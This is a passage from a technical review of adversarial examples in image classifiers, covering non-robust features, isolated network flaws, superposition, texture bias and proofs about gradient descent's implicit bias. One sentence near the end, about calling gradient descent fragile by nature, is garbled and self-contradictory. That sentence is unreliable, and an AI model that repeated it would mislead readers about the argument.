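Standard training on the robustly filtered pictures, with no attacks while the new network trained, raised robust accuracy at r = 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%. The weakness of ordinary networks therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. New networks with a different design from the filter gave the same results, so the pictures didn't simply encode the filter's weights.

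Training on the filtered pictures still gave much less robustness than adversarial training did, partly because the test pictures were unfiltered. At r = 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on test pictures put through the same filter, compared with about 48% on ordinary ones.

### Relabelling attacked pictures

The other experiment starts from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class t and altered the picture with 100 steps of PGD, within an l2 radius of 0.5, so that the network would classify it as t. They then labeled the altered picture t. To a person, the new training set looks like unaltered photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

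When the target class t was random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When t was always the next class in the list, so that every dog was labeled "frog", it classified 43.7% correctly. On ImageNet pictures sorted into nine groups of animals, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The result with the fixed rule is more telling because what a person sees in those training pictures perfectly predicts a label that is wrong. A network that had learned to recognise dogs by their ears and snouts would label clean pictures of dogs as frogs. The new network gave this shifted answer on only 16.2% of clean test pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the altered pictures, the outcome reversed, with 5.8% correct answers and 65.5% shifted ones.

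The new network was trained only on mislabelled pictures and tested on unaltered ones. The small alterations to its training pictures must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in untouched photographs of class t. If they had exploited only quirks of the first network, they would not have helped the new one recognise real frogs. This is why Ilyas and colleagues regard non-robust features as real predictive signals.

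Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the version with random labels. An attack towards "frog" can also slightly strengthen the visible features of frogs, and a new network can learn from this because the random labels make the rest of the visible content uninformative. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust at an l2 radius of 0.25, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean pictures. With the fixed rule, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. So robust features explain some of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that they contributed to the 43.7%.

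Non-robust features could also explain why attacks made for one network often fool another, since both networks probably learned the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

### Adversarial examples that carry no signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing. The attack has a target network f and ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. It looks for an alteration v that minimises

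L(f, x + v, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + v, y)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct class y. At r = 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But a freshly trained network classified only 0.8% of the altered pictures as t, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

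Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule:

| Attack used to alter the training pictures | Correct answers on clean pictures | Shifted answers on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on examples from Nakkiran's attack learned to match the images' visible content with the wrong labels. Some adversarial examples are therefore flaws of a single network, and removing every non-robust feature from the data would not eliminate them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable even without such flaws. They added that their explanation of transfer is consistent with examples that neither transfer to other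 networks nor give a new network useful features to learn.

When Nakkiran used ordinary PGD under the l-infinity limit, the new network gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Networks clearly can learn non-robust features when visible ones compete with them, but which kind dominates depends on the attack and its radius.

Nakkiran also described a task that has no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test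 picture. The network has to change its answer over a very short distance to fit a wrong label on a picture that resembles many correctly labeled ones.

### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a pattern is a real feature if only one kind of training can use it. They rebuilt the two filtered training sets and trained networks on each in four ways, one using standard training with labels and three using no labels. Of the three, contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture, masked modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier to name the class from what each network had learned.

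Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original pictures. For the method that did worst on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 with the robustly filtered pictures and 0.307 with those filtered through an ordinary network. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks with different training goals, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training pictures and that a network learns to associate with a label.

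The comparison with backdoors goes too far in one respect, because a backdoor mark occurs only where someone has put it, while the patterns in the relabelling experiment helped a network classify unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues do show that the usefulness of these patterns depends heavily on the training goal, but the patterns remain useful for a standard classifier, which trains with labels.

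Li and colleagues also doubt that filtering produces much robustness. Under AutoAttack with an l2 radius of 0.5, a network trained on their robustly filtered pictures had 18.93% accuracy, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured. Under an l-infinity limit of 4/255, the lowest accuracy among the four training methods was 0.23%. The l-infinity test is harder, because an alteration within that limit can have an l2 size of up to 0.87. Still, the results show that the filtered pictures don't give robustness to every kind of attack or with every training method.

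### Sorting adversarial examples

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, it matters which kind attacks usually find. In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to tell. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output probabilities. Their score for an adversarial example x + v, which moves the network from class y to class t, is

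score = D(x, x + v) / (average D between clean pictures of classes y and t)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly react, so the attack has found a flaw of one network. A score of 1 means that the alteration changes the copies' output as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class would.

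The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for targeted PGD with 100 steps. The shares cover successful attacks only.

| Radius r | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: attacks scoring below 0.1 | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
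| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual test radius of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network used patterns that the copies also respond to, but at 1/255 most successful attacks did not. The exact shares depend on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.01 gives a share of 23.1% at 1/255. The shares also describe only what PGD finds, not everything within the radius. Nakkiran's attack found isolated flaws at 8/255 almost every time because it searched for them.

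Crawford and colleagues found further support for this division by applying the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time, so isolated flaws are easy to disturb.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly, also affected the two weaknesses differently. It reduced the isolated flaws but left the non-robust features as fragile as before. With SAM, accuracy at r = 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average l2 alteration needed to change the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially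 trained network.

Under this score, agreement between copies counts as evidence of a pattern in the data. But all the copies have the same design and training method, so some of the weaknesses they share could come from the design or training method rather than the data.

Crawford and colleagues also used the score to explain why training on robustly filtered pictures gives less robustness than adversarial training. Their network trained on filtered pictures had 2.0% accuracy at r = 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.1, so isolated flaws can't explain most of the gap. The network seems to have learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to contain none, probably because a network can compute a robust network's features from fragile components.

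### Overlapping feature directions

Another account concerns how a network stores the patterns it finds in images. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described superposition, in which a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so it has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the network must use it to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories.

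If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j from the layer as

readout of j = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The total interference from other features is usually small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

A two-dimensional layer could represent four features, with cat pointing north, dog east, truck south and ship west. Cat and truck point in opposite directions, so the cat readout is the strength of cat minus the strength of truck. Likewise, the dog readout is the strength of dog minus the strength of ship. The correct answer is the feature with the greatest strength.

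| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Cat readout | Dog readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After the attack | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The attack changes each feature's strength by only 0.03, and cat is still the strongest feature, but the network now outputs "dog". If the four features had perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional space, each readout would equal its feature's strength, and the same attack would fail. The changes to truck and ship seem irrelevant to choosing between cat and dog, which may be why real attacks look like noise.

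Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network arranges the directions that represent its features. This account is compatible with non-robust features, since the patterns that predict a label may be fragile partly because of how the network stores them.

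### Three tests of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each one is active less often, so the researchers could control this packing, called superposition, by changing the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. This was an intervention on superposition, but making features rarer also changes the inputs. In the reverse intervention, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features and roughly halved the average interference between them.

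Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis varied robustness instead, using ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at several l2 radii. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may also make a network discard fine detail, and simpler activity could be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. The result shows that robust training changes what a layer contains, but not that superposition causes the vulnerability of real networks.

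Stevinson and colleagues, who first released their study in October 2025, controlled superposition through the width of a layer. Their small networks had to name the class with the most evidence, as in the cat and dog example. The theory predicts the best alteration for turning class j into class k:

change to an input of class i ∝ vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

The alterations that PGD found matched this prediction with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave 0. When the layer was wide enough for perpendicular directions, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes at a fixed width lowered robust accuracy, so the intervention changed how vulnerable these small networks were.

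They also found that attacks may transfer between networks because the networks arrange their directions similarly. When the input features were unrelated, each training run arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The transfer rate was 98% when strong correlations between the inputs forced every run into nearly the same arrangement.

For vision transformers, the main experiments provide correlational evidence. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores and checked whether attacks disturbed the scores of uninvolved classes as the overlap between classes predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They varied the layer's width, but they measured the pattern of the attacks, not how many succeeded. Attacks still worked on networks with the ten-dimensional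 layer, where the overlap explained little of their pattern. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. The experiment used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features treated as robust and 70 weak features, one-thirtieth as large, treated as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. With standard training, the network dropped none at two of those levels.

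This experiment cleanly tests the effect of the training method, but its set-up makes the result unsurprising. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's, or about 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training had already made networks drop more features. The test shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition, but not whether photographs contain features that divide so neatly.

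### Texture and shape

Common corruptions can damage the features a network relies on, even though they aren't designed to exploit them. In 2018, Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues tested whether ImageNet networks rely more on texture or on shape. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 with standard training.

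The experimenters then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category but the large shapes survived. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, chose the shape about 81% of the time. Standard training therefore produces a preference for texture on ordinary photographs, where texture is a good predictor of the label, but not on all training data.

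Training on stylised pictures also made networks more robust to some corruptions, but the preference for shape may not be the cause. Repainting removes texture as a clue and also makes the training pictures much more varied. If the preference for shape were responsible, one would expect the gain to extend to unfamiliar corruptions. In the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, most of the gain disappeared on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. The preference for texture is well established, but how much it contributes to corruption errors is uncertain.

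Texture differs from non-robust features in that people can easily see a texture such as fur, and an attacker may need a large change to turn it into feathers. In both cases, networks with standard training use whatever predicts the label, even where people would rely on something else.

### Robustness over the course of training

A network's reliance on such patterns can also change during training. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared a ResNet-18's internal activity on clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026). In the layers closest to the input, activity on the two versions was most similar early in training and then became less similar. In the deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a clear decline.

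Similar activity is weak evidence on its own, because a layer that hardly responds to the picture would also look stable. Yang and colleagues therefore froze the early layers partway through training and kept training the rest. In a second experiment, they reset the early layers to their weights from earlier in training and then trained them very slowly. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 39.2% of ImageNet-C pictures. Freezing the early layers raised this to 42.5%, and resetting them raised it to 43.1%.

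The gain varied a good deal between network designs. On a hundred ImageNet categories, freezing lowered the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks from 88.0 to 77.2 for a Wide ResNet-50, but only from 94.2 to 92.6 for the small MobileNetV2. Other results sometimes got worse. When Yang and colleagues added weight reversion to AugMix, the average mCE on full ImageNet improved from 73.4 to 72.4, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.1% and the score on ImageNet-C-bar got slightly worse.

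The timing of the freeze raises doubt about the title's claim that robustness emerges early. Yang and colleagues tried freezing the early layers at different points from the start of training to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and robustness was slightly lower the later they froze them. Layers frozen at the very start keep their random initial weights, so the network benefited even when these layers had learned nothing. This is stronger evidence that later training makes the early layers less robust than it is that a robust state first has to develop.

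In a simpler case of training destroying robustness, Nakkiran trained a network on black and white pictures, some of them mislabeled. The network was robust after one epoch, when it had learned to tell black from white but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. Further training raised its accuracy on the training set but made it fragile.

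## Proofs about gradient descent and robustness

A network can become robust during training and then lose that robustness, as Nakkiran's did on the black and white pictures. This raises the question of whether the training algorithm is responsible for brittleness when a robust solution exists. Experiments on photographs can't answer it, because nobody knows how to write down the most robust network for CIFAR-10 and compare it with the one SGD finds. Theorists instead invent data simple enough that they can build a robust network by hand, and then prove what gradient descent finds on the same data. In the formulas below, d is the number of values in an input and n is the number of training examples.

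### The bias toward large margins

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent reaches only some of these solutions, even though the loss does not favour them. This tendency is called implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports that researchers believe it is a key reason why large networks do well on new data instead of merely memorising the training examples.

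The simplest case is a linear classifier with score w·x and labels y of +1 or −1, on data that it can separate perfectly. Its usual loss on one example is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). This approaches zero as the score grows but never reaches it, so training lengthens w forever, and only the direction of w affects the answers. The examples with the lowest scores determine that direction, because an example's influence shrinks exponentially with its score. One with a score of 10 has about seven times the influence of one with a score of 12. In the limit, w points the same way as the solution of

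minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The distance from xᵢ to the boundary is yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖₂. The shortest w that meets the conditions therefore maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. So for linear classifiers, the bias of gradient descent favours l2 robustness.

Most of the proofs concern networks with one more layer:

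f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each of the m terms is a neuron, and the sign of f(x) is the answer. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, switches a neuron off when its input is negative. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that these networks have a similar bias. Once the training loss is small enough, the direction of the full list of weights θ approaches a stationary point of

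minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum (the KKT conditions) but may not be a minimum. The proof assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

This problem looks like the linear one, but ‖θ‖ now measures the weights of both layers and no longer determines the distance between an example and the boundary. A network can have small weights even when its boundary is very close to the data.

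### A robust network that training avoids

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training examples, each of which has the value √d in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks fit them, both with one neuron per example and an outgoing weight equal to that example's label:

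- In the thresholded network, neuron j computes max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1).
- In the plain network, neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ·x/d).

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. In the thresholded network, the −1 term keeps a neuron off unless the input is close to that neuron's own example. No change to the input shorter than √d/2 can switch the right neuron off or a wrong one on, so for d = 10,000 the network withstands any change shorter than 50. In the plain network, the neurons for all other examples sit exactly at the point where they switch on. A shift of length 2√2, or about 2.8, slightly activates all d/2 neurons of the opposite class, and their combined effect reverses the answer.

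The plain network is nevertheless the better solution to the margin problem, because thresholds increase the sum of squared weights. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weight by the same constant without changing the output. When d = 10,000 and the constants are chosen to minimize the sum, it is about 20,000 for the thresholded network and 200 for the plain one.

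Vardi and colleagues then proved a general result. Suppose that the n training examples have length √d, that no two have a dot product larger than q in size, and that n is at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)). Suppose also that each class has at least some fixed share of the examples. Then for every network at a stationary point of the margin problem, there is one vector z, a multiple of

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

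with length of order √(d/n), that reverses the answer on all the training examples. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Yet a network with one neuron per example could have withstood changes of order √d.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which force each neuron's incoming weights to be a weighted sum of training examples:

wⱼ = vⱼ · (sum over i of λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

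Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i switches neuron j on and 0 if it doesn't. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the network's output on each is exactly +1 or −1. Subtracting z from a positive example lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input of every neuron with a negative one. Some of the negative-weight neurons may be off at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so a small part of the shift switches them on. The rest moves the output from 1 to −1 or below.

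The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights. Since z depends only on the training data, the same shift fools every network that training could converge to. This matches two observations in real networks: attacks transfer between networks, and a single "universal" perturbation can fool a network on many pictures.

The theorem covers only training examples, and only when there are fewer of them than input dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also ran simulations well beyond that limit, with up to 1,000 dimensions and as many as d^1.5 examples, where d is the number of dimensions. At least 92% of the examples lay at the margin, and a single small shift still reversed the network's answer on all of those. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so there was no pattern to generalise, and training continued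 until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far past the point where an engineer would stop.

### Clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. In a task that separates animals from vehicles, the clusters might be breeds of dog and types of truck.

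The effect is easy to calculate if the centres μ₁ to μₖ are exactly perpendicular, half belong to each class, and the noise is negligible. Consider a network with only two neurons, one for the average of each class:

f(x) = max(0, sum over positive j of μⱼ·x/d) − max(0, sum over negative j of μⱼ·x/d)

At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. An attacker now subtracts a small multiple t of every positive centre and adds the same multiple of every negative centre. The first term falls to 1 − tk/2 and the second rises to tk/2, so

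output = 1 − tk, which reaches zero at t = 1/k

The shift consists of k perpendicular pieces of length t√d, so its total length is t√(kd) = √(d/k).

Now give each cluster its own neuron, as Frei and colleagues do in their robust network:

g(x) = sum over j of yⱼ · max(0, 4μⱼ·x/d − 2)

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron has an input of 2 and all the others have −2. A shift of length s changes each of these inputs by at most 4s/√d. If s is below √d/2, each input changes by less than 2, so the cluster's neuron stays on, the others stay off, and the answer can't change.

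With d = 10,000 and k = 100, a shift of length 10 fools the averaging network. The network with a neuron per cluster withstands shifts of order √d, which is 100, or ten times larger. The exact figure is 50 because of the factor of one half. Each extra cluster adds another direction in which the averaging network is sensitive, and the attacker can exploit all of them at once, whereas the other network responds to only one direction near each example.

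Real training may not produce exactly this averaging network, but Frei and colleagues proved that, on their clustered data, every network at a stationary point of the margin problem has the same weakness. With high probability, such a network classifies new examples correctly, but adding the same shift, of order √(d/k), to each example reverses nearly all of those answers. By contrast, a network with one neuron per cluster withstands shifts of size √d/8, even when the data are noisy. The proof of the weakness requires only about k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster, and again holds for any number of neurons.

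This fragility does not come from the data. If the clusters are tight, even simply copying the label of the nearest training example withstands shifts of order √d. The network also does not overfit, since the same KKT conditions that make it fragile guarantee its accuracy on new examples.

The averaged direction is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelling experiment showed that such features carry real information about the label. It predicts the class almost perfectly, but a small shift in the input reverses the prediction. The individual clusters that make up the average are each robust, so in this model the fragility comes from how training combines them.

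### Averaged features and finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent finds the averaging network on data of this kind. They tracked each step of training in a two-layer network with fixed outgoing weights, starting from small random incoming weights. After a finite number of steps, every neuron's incoming weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The earlier proofs describe only the limit of infinite training.

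They then trained the network to predict each input's cluster instead of its class, and added up the cluster probabilities within each class. With these labels, gradient descent aligned each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the combined classifier was robust to perturbations of order √d.

Finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly but fails under a shift of order √(d/k), because each neuron responds to every cluster centre in its class, not only its own. Gradient descent instead learns a robust network from k labels, through the same bias that produced a fragile one from two labels.

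They also tested the idea on images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The network trained on ten labels identified the group more accurately under l2-bounded PGD attacks. The same happened on MNIST when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

This is unlikely to give much protection in practice, because ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels or a thousand ImageNet labels still have a robust accuracy of zero. Perhaps each class still contains many clusters, such as dogs in different poses, and the networks average over them. Or averaging may be only a small part of what makes deep networks fragile. The experiments with merged classes don't distinguish between these possibilities.

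### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the neuron. Their neuron, the polynomial ReLU, outputs

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. Suppose a class has 50 perpendicular clusters. A neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each centre. With p = 3, its output on each cluster is 2% of an ordinary ReLU's. A neuron pointing at one centre keeps its full output on that cluster, which favours learning the clusters separately.

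Min and Vidal scaled the cluster centres to length 1. They proved that a shift slightly longer than 1/√k makes the averaging classifier err, while a per-cluster classifier with p of at least 2 withstands shifts up to nearly √2/2, or about 0.71. They conjectured but did not prove that training leads to the averaging classifier when p = 1 and to the per-cluster one when p is 3 or somewhat more. Li and colleagues proved the p = 1 part of the conjecture in a slightly different setting.

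A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They showed that gradient flow with p > 2 comes close to the per-cluster classifier without any adversarial examples in training. They also proved that no classifier can withstand attacks larger than 0.71 on these data. Two perpendicular centres of length 1 are √2 apart, so an attacker who can move a point half that distance can always cross the boundary.

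The proof uses a squared loss and needs every cluster to have a neuron that starts out clearly closest to it, which random starting weights don't provide in high dimensions. In simulations, random starts still led to the robust classifier. Adding layers alone didn't help, since ReLU networks with two and four layers both didn't learn a robust classifier when tested with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions.

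On the MNIST odd-or-even task, networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate on clean digits. The theory would suggest that their neurons learned the individual digits, but they did not. Min and Vidal observed a greater variety of patterns in the hidden layer and think this caused the gain, but they did not prove it.

I would therefore not call gradient descent fragile by nature, was the natural reading of the earlier theorems.

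### Explanations that don't depend on the algorithm

Other researchers have proved that fragility can arise regardless of the algorithm used to train the network. One possible cause is a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Each coordinate of an example has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ of order d^¼. A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. A short calculation shows that robustness under an l-infinity limit requires more examples.

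Average n training examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones, and use the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. The typical score of a new example is about d. The noise left in each weight has a size of about σ/√n, so an attacker can lower the score by roughly

r · d · σ/√n

The attack fails only if this is less than d, which requires n to exceed r²σ², which is of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about r²√d/log d examples, the expected robust accuracy is barely above one half. For an ImageNet-sized input and r = 0.25, r²√d is about 24, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

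The result depends on the data. If every value is +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered value to the nearer of the two, and a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve there. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images.

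Another explanation concerns size. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of high-dimensional data with noisy labels, a network with P weights that fits the training set closely must have a slope somewhere of at least about

√(nd/P)

The slope is the change in output per unit change in input. About n weights can fit n examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd, where d is the number of values in each example. For MNIST, with 60,000 pictures of 784 values, nd is about 47 million. A network with 470,000 weights would need slopes about ten times as steep as one with 47 million. The practical requirement is probably much lower, since handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes a related argument that if the perturbed data are harder to fit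 than the clean data, a network that minimises the clean loss may fit the simple features and ignore the complex robust ones.

High-dimensional geometry is a third candidate explanation. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With an error rate of 0.1%, that distance is 0.14, less than half the gap between the spheres. The reasoning is the same as for noisy pictures, and it applies to any classifier with that error rate, whatever method produced it.

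Finally, networks are fragile even before training. A wide two-layer network with random weights can be scaled so that its output is around 1 on a d-dimensional input of length √d. Its gradient with respect to the input then also has a length of around 1. A step of about that length along the gradient can therefore change the sign of the output, even though an input the size of an ImageNet picture has a length of 388. Vardi and colleagues list proofs of this for several kinds of random ReLU network, but point out that a trained network is no longer random.

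### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these results are compatible because they describe different obstacles. A smooth fit may require enough weights, but they aren't sufficient, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to networks of any width. More data isn't sufficient either, since the trained network stays fragile even when the clustered training set is very large. The geometric bound is also consistent with the cluster results, because a network with a neuron per cluster makes almost no errors and so can keep them far away.

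Random starting weights can still affect a network after training. If the data vary in only a few directions, gradient descent hardly changes the weights in the remaining ones, so any fragility there at the start remains. This is why Min and Vidal found that small starting weights were critical to their robust result.

Two of the claims can't both be true for the same data and radius. One is that no classifier is both accurate and robust, and the other is that such a classifier exists but gradient descent doesn't find it. Several theorems prove the first claim for particular distributions. It seems unlikely to hold for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, given the estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked pictures correctly.

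Adversarial training is a more direct test. It raises robust accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 pictures from zero to about 44%. A shortage of data or weights can't explain that difference, though it may well explain part of the gap between 44% and 90%. Adversarial training also uses SGD, so the brittleness comes from combining SGD with a loss that rewards only clean accuracy. Under that loss, SGD's implicit bias determines which of the accurate networks training finds.

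### How far the theorems reach

The margin theorem requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Shortcut connections between layers break this rule, so Vardi counts ResNets among the networks whose bias researchers don't yet understand well. Most networks in the experiments on photographs are ResNets or transformers.

The proofs also assume that examples lie unusually close to their cluster centres. For 100 perpendicular clusters and inputs the size of ImageNet pictures, Frei and colleagues' condition holds only if the noise per value is below about 0.008. A typical example is then at a distance of about 3 from its cluster's centre, which has length 388. Li and colleagues require the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions showed the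 same averaging, so the true requirement is probably much weaker.

Training time is a further gap. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The bias here is entirely helpful, and the boundary approaches the best position, zero. But its distance from zero shrinks only like

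constant / ln(t)

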